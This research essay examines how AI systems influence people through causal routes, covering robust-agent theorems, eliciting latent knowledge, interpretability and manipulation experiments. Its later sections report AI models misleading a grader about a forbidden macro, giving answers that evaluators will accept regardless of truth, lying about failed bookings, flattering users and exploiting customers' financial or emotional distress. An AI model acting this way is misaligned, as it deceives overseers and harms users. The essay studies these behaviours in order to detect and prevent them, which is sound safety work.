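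The designer could come closer by recording only whether a reader was fervently for, because the click rates within a group would then differ by at most 0.2 instead of 0.5. But the designer would need to know the click rates of the four states to choose this division, and most people asked to record a reader's opinion would record which side the reader is on.

Putting both levels in one graph generally doesn't solve the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues show why with a list of numbers, their average, and a third quantity that depends on the average plus some noise. Once the average is known, the individual numbers add no information about the third quantity, and once the individual numbers are known, neither does the average. No causal graph can represent both facts while showing that the third quantity depends on the others. Their alternative, the factored space model, treats any function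 of the underlying variables as a variable in its own right. With ordinary causal graphs, a designer needs two models and a mapping between them, and the mapping can be wrong even if both models are right.

Some differences between models are harmless. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give the example of a robot that moves a red and a blue block. Two models might store the blocks in opposite slots and still lead to the same predictions and decisions. Kori and Russo argue that models should need to agree only on what their intended use requires.

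That standard is stricter for a path-specific objective than for prediction. Kori and Russo cite work showing that, under some assumptions, data can reveal hidden variables only up to a reversible mixing of them. An agent might therefore represent the sum and the difference of a reader's opinion and anxiety rather than each one separately. This would not affect its predictions of clicks, but a designer who wanted to hold opinion fixed would have to know which combination of the agent's variables represents it.

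### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent that has to perform well in many environments needs more than a model that fits its training data. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which performs well under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward.

They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. The changes are local interventions, which apply a fixed rule to a variable, such as setting it to a constant or flipping it, without looking at the other variables. An intervention may happen only with some probability. The agent learns which intervention is in force and chooses a policy without further training. If its regret is zero under all such interventions, its policies determine the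 causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the reward. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

If model A is true, an AI with model B would give treatment 0 to patients on the second drug. Their success rate would be 0.2 instead of 0.8, so the AI's regret would be 0.6. If model B is true, an AI with model A would have a regret of 0.4. An AI that keeps its regret below 0.4 among these patients therefore cannot be using the wrong one of the two models.

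The proof recovers the numbers by finding the points where the agent changes its decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan give a small example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, which we retell here with a recommender as the agent. The agent offers one of two topics, 0 or 1, and gets a reward of 1 if the reader prefers that topic. An observer wants to know whether mood affects preference. In fact, 70% of readers in a low mood prefer topic 0, compared with only 10% of those in a high mood.

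1. Put all readers in a low mood. The agent offers topic 0 and is right 70% of the time.
2. Now leave a reader's preference alone with probability *q*, and otherwise set it to topic 1. Topic 0 is then right with probability 0.7*q*, and topic 1 with probability 1 − 0.7*q*.
3. Lower *q* from 1. An optimal agent switches to topic 1 when the two probabilities are equal, at *q* = 5/7.
4. The observer, who did not know the figure 0.7, calculates it from the switching point as 1/(2*q*).
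5. Put all readers in a high mood and set some preferences to topic 0 instead. The agent now switches at *q* = 5/9, which means that 90% of these readers prefer topic 1 and 10% prefer topic 0.

The share of people who prefer topic 0 differs between the moods, so mood affects preference. The observer has learned this just by watching which topic the agent offers.

The observer's estimate is less precise if the agent is imperfect. An agent that tolerates a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between about *q* = 0.68 and *q* = 0.75 in the low-mood case, and the observer would estimate the share at between 67% and 74%. This margin could hide a weak effect of mood, and Richens and Everitt note that the recovered graph may omit weak arrows. Their theorem also excludes some finely balanced environments. For example, if a variable changes how much the reward varies but not its average, the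 best policy never depends on that variable, so an observer cannot detect it from the policy.

### Why this helps and hurts the designer

The theorem limits how far a robust agent's model can diverge from a correct graph. Richens and Everitt see this as an answer to critics who think causal definitions of harm or manipulation are impractical because causal models are hard to obtain. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent will have learned such a model and that people can extract it from the agent's behaviour.

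But the agent's model has to approximate the true graph, which may differ from the designer's. In the news feed, clicks were 0.2 + 0.3 × opinion + 0.4 × anxiety, and the designer's graph left out anxiety. Suppose alarming posts also lose 0.5 clicks because some readers find them tiresome. An alarming post then gets 0.2 more clicks than a plain one. If something else, such as a new page design, keeps readers calm, it gets 0.2 fewer. An agent trained to maximise clicks with regret below 0.2 in both conditions must show alarming posts in the first and plain posts in the second. Its policy must therefore reflect the effect of anxiety, even if no one told it about anxiety.

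A capable agent is likely to have found a route that the designer missed, and an objective based on the designer's graph will reward it for using that route. The lower an agent's regret, the less room it has to overlook weak routes. Improving the agent without correcting the graph could therefore make the omission more harmful.

Extracting the agent's model would help only partly. The observer in the recommender example had to know to vary readers' moods, and an experiment on anxiety in the news feed would likewise require someone to suspect first that anxiety mattered. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm works out the arrows between variables, but the observer must already know the full list. It could correct the graph if the designer had listed anxiety but drawn its arrows wrongly, but not if the designer had left anxiety out.

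### Assumptions and extensions

The 2024 theorem requires low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable. For a recommender, this would include interventions on readers' moods and beliefs, and no company tests its system that widely. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned only some of the causal structure. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect a real recommender to have a fairly good causal model, but it doesn't show which arrows that model contains.

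The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that its reward depends on. It therefore applies to a system that predicts clicks, but not to one that earns them by changing readers. Richens and Everitt thought the assumption mainly simplified the proofs, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version without it. Their workshop version requires an optimal agent, a known reward function and known direct effects of the action. In the news feed, those direct effects are the arrows from posts to opinion and anxiety, which the designer knows least about.

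Telling the agent which intervention has occurred strengthens the theorem, even if it is unrealistic, because adapting to an unannounced change is at least as hard and so requires at least as much knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that are not told of changes and see only their own history, so any knowledge they have of their environment must be in their memory.

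Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced changes in the environment with a variety of goals. They considered agents that can pursue sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They proved that such an agent's policy determines the probability *P* of each transition from one state to another after a given action, with an error of at most

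√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent is optimal on sequences of 51 sub-goals, its model's error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1. If the agent is only half as successful as the best one, the maximum error rises to just 0.14. So even agents that often fail at long sequences need an accurate model. But for a transition with a probability of 0.01, the maximum error is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent could be unaware that one reader in a hundred reacts badly to a post.

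The same paper proves that we can learn nothing definite about these probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. Such an agent may still have a detailed model, but its competence does not show that it needs one. This is consistent with the argument for training agents one step at a time, as *MONA* does, because an agent that never has to plan ahead has less need to learn how people change.

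The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and can get from any state to any other. Neither assumption holds for people, whose thoughts are hidden and who may leave a platform for good. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden states but notes an exception. If all states produce the same observation, the best policy does not depend on how the states change, so nobody can recover those changes from the policy. An agent could therefore remain ignorant of distress that never affects what it observes. But when anxiety produces clicks, the agent can observe them and has an incentive to learn about the anxiety.

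In all these results, the observer knows the agent's goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that without further assumptions, an observer cannot infer both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. A designer knows the reward used in training but may not know the trained agent's goal.

Levine also stresses that the agent's competent choices imply the recovered model. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not show how, or whether, the agent represents that model internally. He asks whose variables the recovered model uses, and whether two models that predict equally well must have concepts that translate into each other. Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents" gives conditions under which they must, even when the models agree only approximately. The four states of mind show why a designer would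 need to check such conditions before relying on a translation. Every state has a place in the designer's record, but a record of "for" does not show whether the reader is mild or fervent. Without a translation, the designer could try to train the agent to report what it knows in the designer's terms.

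## A weather reporter: whether an agent can be trained to report what it knows

If a capable agent has learned about a route that the designer's graph leaves out, the designer could try asking the agent about it. Developers already train language models to answer questions by rewarding good answers, and they could train a recommender the same way to answer questions about its readers. But nobody can check the answers to the most useful questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates it using causal influence diagrams and proves a limit on what training by feedback can guarantee.

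The main example is an AI agent that answers questions about the weather. It reads reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the developers reward the answers they judge correct. They can check an answer about temperature against the report, but nobody measures sunshine. Sunshine influences the measurements, so the agent can often guess it from them, but the developers cannot compare the guess with the truth. In the diagram, arrows lead from sunshine to the measurements but not to the reward.

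A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and otherwise latent. Astronomers knew of Neptune only through irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. The same variable can be latent for one party and observable for another. Two parties with the same data can also differ in what they infer from it. A drone's software may work out the shapes of nearby objects from laser measurements that its operator also receives but cannot read. The problem depends on whether the variable is latent for the person asking. In the news feed, anxiety is latent for a designer who records only posts, clicks and opinions.

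### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true causal model of the environment from the agent's subjective model, which represents its beliefs. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. Formally, the answer *y* to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible value *y*′,

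P(Y = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = *y*′ | what the agent observes),

where both probabilities come from the agent's subjective model.

A football referee can make a wrong call while honestly reporting what he believes. Suppose one referee relies on linesmen who judge offside correctly 99% of the time. When they are wrong, he repeats their mistake because he lacks the information to correct it. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he believes somebody has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He has all the information he needs but a bad model of where it comes from.

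Honesty in this sense concerns only the agent's best guess. An agent that thinks there is a 40% chance a post works through anxiety can honestly answer that it doesn't. Asking for probabilities would reveal the 40%, and some scoring rules reward forecasters for stating their real probabilities. But these rules require the true outcome, which the designer doesn't know.

### When correct feedback rewards honesty

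Suppose a video review later shows whether each offside call was correct, and the referee earns a bonus for each correct call. He maximises his expected bonus by making the call he thinks is more likely to be correct, which is the honest one. This holds even for the referee who wrongly suspects bribery. Correct feedback therefore rewards honesty if the agent pursues only that reward and its answer has no other consequences.

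Friedl and colleagues also prove that under stronger conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same. One condition is that the agent's observations settle the question, so that the true model gives a single answer probability 1. Another is that the agent is capable enough, even after changes it has been told about. If it is told that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind", it must stop relying on the gauge.

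The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent with low regret must have a nearly correct causal model. The agent gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − *k* × regret, where *k* depends on the environment. If that probability exceeds one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess. If *k* were 5, a regret below 0.1 would be enough.

These conditions are hard to meet when the questions are about people. A record of posts and clicks does not determine whether a reader is anxious, so even a perfectly capable and honest agent would sometimes be wrong. A recommender's answers also have consequences, whereas the proof assumes they have none. Suppose the news feed's agent reports that alarming posts work through anxiety, and the designer responds by holding anxiety at its baseline. The alarming post's score then falls from 0.6 to 0.2. An agent that plans ahead and is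 rewarded for clicks as well as answers would have an incentive to withhold that report.

For systems that also act in the world, Friedl and colleagues suggest combining the two rewards, for instance by using the lower one. The agent would then also lose its reward for the task if the developers caught a wrong answer, but it would lose nothing if they accepted one.

### Answering as the evaluator would

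Evaluators also have to guess at what they cannot observe, so an agent could learn to give the answer it expects them to accept, regardless of what it believes. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator.

In an invented example, the weather reporter's evaluators assume that the sun shone if the day was warm and dry. The agent has learned that frosty, dry, windless days are usually sunny too. The table shows the reward for an honest answer and for a simulated one.

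| Kind of day | Sunshine | Evaluators' guess | Reward for honest answer | Reward for simulated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and dry | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Cool and wet | No | No | 1 | 1 |
| Frosty, dry and windless | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |

If one training day in ten is frosty, the honest agent averages 0.9 and the simulator averages 1. Any agent that performs optimally in training must then be a simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the evaluators make learnable mistakes, meaning that, given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Random mistakes do less damage. If the evaluators pressed the wrong button one time in ten, the honest answer would still earn 0.9 on average and the opposite answer 0.1.

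The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluators make no mistakes during training. In the example, this means leaving out the frosty days. The proof is as follows.

1. Consider two goals the agent might have. One is to give the most probable answer, and the other is to match the evaluators' verdict.
2. The evaluators are always right in training, so both goals favour the same answers there. A capable agent with either goal earns the full reward.
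3. Under some conditions outside training, the evaluators would be wrong. The two goals then favour different answers.
4. If the training procedure is indifferent between agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce the agent that matches the evaluators.

Friedl and colleagues give a more practical example, in which an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and an agent learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is faulty. The difference would show only with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, where an honest agent would be most useful.

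More training data of the same kind would not distinguish the two agents. Better evaluators would make the disagreements rarer, but the theorem applies as long as the evaluators would be wrong in at least one situation.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. An agent trained on accurate feedback might be honest almost always, which would make its answers valuable even without a guarantee of honesty.

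The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. The paper defines a training procedure as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Real training algorithms favour some solutions over others, even when both fit the data. Honesty is arguably the simpler solution, because a simulator has to model the evaluators as well as the weather. But a language model has already learned a great deal about what people tend to say, so modelling the evaluators may add little complexity. Nobody can currently settle this by argument, but if a developer could show that training favoured honest agents, the theorem would not apply.

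Using a separate system that only answers questions would not avoid the problem, since Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents. A procedure that inspects the system's internal workings might avoid the problem, because two systems that give identical answers may compute them differently.

### Asking about routes

Friedl and colleagues consider only questions about the value of a variable, such as whether the sun was shining. The theorem does not cover questions about causal structure, including the one a designer would most like to ask: "by which routes does this message affect the reader?" They also assume that the developers and the agent use the same variables. Applying their argument to routes is therefore an inference.

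The inference is discouraging if the evaluators mark answers against the designer's graph. In the news feed, this graph contains a route through opinion and a direct arrow for the post's own appeal. An agent that recited the graph would get full marks, while one that answered "through opinion and anxiety" would lose marks. The feedback would train the agent to leave out the route through anxiety, which is the one the designer wanted to find. The agent could learn this mistake easily because the graph is the same every time.

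The designer could instead ask only about messages whose routes earlier experiments had established. All the marks would then be correct, but an honest agent would get the same score as one that named the routes its evaluators recognised. The second agent would still leave out anxiety when asked about a new message, because the evaluators did not know about that route. By the reasoning of the impossibility theorem, the marks alone could not ensure that training produced the honest agent.

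A question such as "how anxious will this reader be after seeing the post?" comes closer to the form that the theorem covers, but someone must first think to ask about anxiety. The agent's model may have no variable for anxiety, and Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean in that case. Such an agent could sincerely report that it knows of no route through anxiety.

Asking the agent is still worthwhile, because it may name a human state that nobody had listed, which would give the designer a specific suggestion to test by experiment. If it names only familiar routes, the designer learns little, because a simulator would give the same answer as an honest agent with nothing to add.

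### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network represents from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. A designer could use their methods to look for the agent's variables without relying on the agent's reports.

The largest interpretability teams have scaled back their ambition to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) described how the Google DeepMind team had turned from reverse-engineering networks to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

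One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

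Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than the field had believed. He re-examines an image model whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He offers this as a working hypothesis about networks in general. If it holds for large language models, researchers could go through a model's variables one by one and might find a human state that no designer had listed.

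### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so no person has to know the right answer or judge whether a description is true.

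This avoids the evaluator's mistakes, but the two models could in principle reconstruct the activations using a private code, in which the text does not mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning carries most of the information. The descriptions captured only 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

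The method has already uncovered a mistaken belief about a user's first language, which no one had listed as a variable to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions indicated that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The only obvious clue was a mention of vodka, but the idea appeared in the descriptions before the word did, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers later found faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

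The descriptions have also revealed models reasoning about how to satisfy a grader. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then added a line to its script stating that it had used none. According to the descriptions, the line was a way to mislead the grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. This is close to what an evaluation simulator does, and it suggests that the problem the theorem describes is a practical one.

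Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to check whether they reflect something that affects behaviour. In one test, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, while the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, used the second model to convert the edit into a change in the activations, and applied that change. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often. In a similar test, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the edit worked only about half the time.

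The descriptions often contain invented details. Statements about the general theme of a text are more reliable than specific ones, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby points. "The user seems worried" would therefore be more reliable than "the second headline worried the user".

### What a model represents about its user

Other tools look for a model's beliefs about users directly. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes decoders trained to read these beliefs from a model's activations. One concern was that a model might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's unfounded fears. The decoders were more accurate than asking the model, worked in new contexts, and predicted how the model would behave after the researchers altered particular beliefs. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang,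 Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that translates activations into a short list of concepts, then answers questions from that list. The method can reveal information that a model hides or fails to report, such as a secret hint it has received.

A related tool, the Jacobian lens, is used to find the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It reads out concepts from a layer by measuring how small changes there affect later computation, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, modified it by grouping similar activations and discarding groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version was better at finding intermediate variables that the model used in its reasoning, though they describe the results as preliminary.

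These tools can show that a model holds a particular belief about its user, and editing experiments can show that the belief affects its replies. They are less able to show that a belief is absent. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a decoder trained on labelled examples has seen only beliefs that researchers had labels for, and must generalise to everything else. If none of those labels covered anxiety, the decoder's failure to report anxiety is weak evidence that the model doesn't believe the user is anxious. The text descriptions need no labels, but they leave part of each activation undescribed. Researchers also can't observe the model's true belief directly to compare it with a reading, so they have to check whether readings change as expected when they change the input.

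Rewarding an agent according to these readings would bring back the original problem. The decoder would replace the evaluator, and the agent could learn activations that produce favourable readings.

What a model believes about a user is also different from how its messages affect that user. The belief that a user speaks Russian, or is paranoid, is about the user's current state. A designer looking for a missing route would need to find the model's expectation of how a message will change the user, then show that altering this expectation changes which message the model chooses. There may be no such expectation to find, even in an agent that frightens people.

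## Chat assistants: influence through the permitted reply

A chat assistant cannot do its job without influencing people. Someone who asks about a medicine wants the reply to change their beliefs, and someone who writes after a bad day may want to feel better. The designer therefore has to permit the route from the reply through the user's beliefs and feelings, although flattery and pressure use the same route. The theorem about path-specific objectives gives no protection against either, even if the designer's graph is complete and the agent's model matches it exactly, because the theorem covers only the states that the designer holds fixed.

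### Help and flattery on the same route

Suppose an assistant learns from users' ratings. In the graph, an arrow leads from the reply to the user's beliefs and feelings, and another leads from those to the rating. A user describes a business plan with a serious flaw and asks for an opinion. The assistant can thank them for sharing it, point out the flaw, praise the plan, or cite an invented market study. With made-up figures, the rating out of 10 is

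2 + 4 × informed + 5 × flattered,

where "informed" is 1 if the user thinks they have learned something, and "flattered" is 1 if praise has pleased them. The thank-you is the default action and leaves both at 0.

| Effects held at baseline | Thanks | Points out flaw | Praises plan | Invents study | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 | Praise |
| All beliefs and feelings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Any |
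| Those of praise | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | Flaw or invented study |
| Those of praise and false claims | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Flaw |

If the designer cuts the whole route, the assistant has no incentive to say anything useful, but if the route stays open, praise scores highest. A better objective has to split the reply into parts and treat their effects separately. Separating praise from claims removes the reward for flattery, but the invented study still scores as well as the truth because the user can't tell them apart. Separating true claims from false ones fixes this, but somebody has to know which claims are true. A designer who could check every claim could reward accuracy directly and would have little need for a path-specific objective.

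Real sentences are harder to divide into information and pressure than this. "This is the cheaper option" may be useful information for one customer and pressure on another who has just said they can't pay the rent.

### Training on simulated ratings

The example assumes that flattery earns higher ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeated the following cycle.

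1. The assistant answers simulated users, drawn from about 128,000 opening prompts.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The program treats the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. It adjusts the assistant towards the first group and away from the second.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to drink, gamble or steal, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them, so the assistant learned to encourage them. In another, the assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave low ratings when told about it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a third, users were undecided about something risky, such as trying cigarettes. Those who went ahead were in a better mood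 for the rest of the conversation, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks. The assistant also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few cycles, and similar ones appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first runs, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing in users who preferred good advice. Each user had a profile, and the profiles of the susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate answers.

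A rough calculation shows why the assistant needed to tell susceptible users from others. Suppose a harmful reply gains 4 rating points with a susceptible user and loses 4 with anyone else. The reply then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the assistant needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others.

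The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for the susceptible and blue for the rest. The assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility, perhaps because its safety training had made it careful with people described as gullible. Colour served as a proxy variable, like the knowledge of mace technique in the mobile game. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, the assistant could identify susceptible users only through conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. Removing sensitive traits from an assistant's inputs would therefore give users little protection.

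This experiment bears directly on incentives, because the same model behaved well before training and the ratings pushed it towards harm. However, the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails and a risky choice that reliably improves someone's mood are unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them.

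The influence also had to work quickly, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm significantly. This assistant needed no long-term effect on its users, unlike the recommender that gained by changing who stayed on the platform.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, provides evidence from real users. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of sound answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

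OpenAI's fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, there was already some pressure towards sycophancy before the update, but the main signal outweighed it, much as a large enough penalty could outweigh the incentive to show alarming posts in the news feed.

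OpenAI had also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because users had responded well. The trial therefore checked the model with much the same signal that had helped to train it. In the graph, the trial and the training signal both measure how users respond at the end of the route, so OpenAI could not tell from either whether users liked a reply because it informed them or because it flattered them.

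The GPT-4o episode involved real users, but it does not isolate the effect of ratings as the simulated experiment by Williams and colleagues does. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that several changes had contributed. It did not report a comparison in which only the rating signal was missing. Because the episode and the experiment agree, it is fairly likely that ratings reward sycophancy.

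### Tests in which researchers supplied the goal

Three studies from 2026 tested newer models by giving them a goal in the prompt. Such tests can show that a model is able to influence people and which methods it chooses when given a goal. Because the researchers supply the goal, the tests can't show that training rewards influence.

The largest study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. For one group, the researchers also instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and social pressure. For the other, they did not mention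 these techniques and instructed it not to deceive the participant. A third group read cards that argued for one side and did not talk to the model.

The researchers measured whether people strengthened or reversed their initial opinion, and whether they acted on it. In the policy study, for instance, participants could sign a petition or donate part of their payment. (The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious.)

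| Subject | Conversation compared with cards | Added effect of telling the model to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More opinion change and more willingness to sign petitions | None found |
| Finance | More opinion change and more money staked | More people strengthened their opinion |
| Health | Fewer people strengthened their opinion when the model had no instruction to manipulate | More people reversed their opinion |

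The model had the most influence in finance and the least in health. Part of this difference may come from the cards, which in the health study were reviews from focus groups and were unusually effective. Participants also found the model less engaging and more repetitive on health. Results also differed between countries, mostly between India and the other two, so a test in one setting doesn't reliably predict results in another.

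In the policy conversations, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less opinion change. They may have backfired, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. Either way, counting manipulative phrases is an unreliable way to measure influence. Measuring changes in belief and behaviour captures influence, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from persuasion by a good argument.

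### Using what a customer has disclosed

A business that puts an assistant on its website can give it a goal that customers never see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether such assistants exploit what customers say about themselves. In their opening example, an airline customer must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When its hidden goal was to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

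The full study covered 15 models, 540 everyday decisions and 619,600 replies. For each decision, Jiang and colleagues found out which of two options a model preferred, then made the other option the business's goal. Each customer message had two versions, one disclosing a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and the other saying the opposite.

This design separates exploiting a weakness from ordinary selling. Adding a goal may lead a model to bring up customers' finances whether they are rich or poor. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured

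(increase in exploitation when the customer discloses a difficulty) − (increase when the customer says the opposite).

"Exploitation" here means using the customer's stated situation as a reason or as pressure to accept what the business wants. Across the nine open-source models, this difference was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 for emotional distress. Customers who said they understood little were exploited slightly less than those who said they understood a lot, and having nobody to talk to had no effect.

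The basic instruction was only to get the customer to take an option, and the models chose on their own to use the customer's difficulties to do it. They also adapted the argument to the difficulty. They mostly told anxious customers that the option would bring relief, while they told those short of money that the cost was really a saving or an investment.

Fourteen of the 15 models pursued the hidden goal, and 12 exploited distress or financial strain. The exceptions suggest what developers can achieve. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the business's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 31.3% under the basic instruction, but it was less likely to appeal to financial concerns when the customer was poor. In one case, it advised a customer short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

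The study measured replies and not their effects on people, and it doesn't show what the models' training rewarded. It does show a limit on any graph a developer draws for training. The business adds its goal after training, so the developer's graph has no arrow from the customer's choice to that goal. Nobody has tested whether a model trained with a path-specific objective would still refuse to use a customer's distress once a prompt gave it a reason to.

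### When one means is blocked

Blocking one kind of influence can move an assistant to another, because the remaining kinds can still serve its goal. In the mobile game, the agent stopped deceiving players and had them robbed instead. Williams and colleagues found a similar shift in the booking assistant. When they used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings. But it learned to discourage people from booking at all, which left them with no failed booking to complain about. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

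The filtering model missed this because a question about the weather looks like ordinary advice. Its input included the failed bookings, and its instructions explained that the user could not see them and that hiding an error was an example of deception.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 test scenarios, offers evidence that instructions can change how manipulative a model is. Models talked with a simulated user for four turns, and another model scored each conversation for 15 kinds of manipulation on a scale from 0 to 10. The study repeated the test on two models with added instructions. One set told the model to prioritise a particular outcome, such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. The other told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores changed as follows.

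| Kind of manipulation | Told to pursue an outcome | Told to respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Claiming false authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Offering concessions as bait | −0.23 | −0.39 |
| Encouraging dependence | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |

Under pressure to achieve an outcome, the model relied less on false information and more on emotional control. Yue and colleagues conclude that such goals may lead models to use more covert emotional strategies instead of overtly manipulating what users think.

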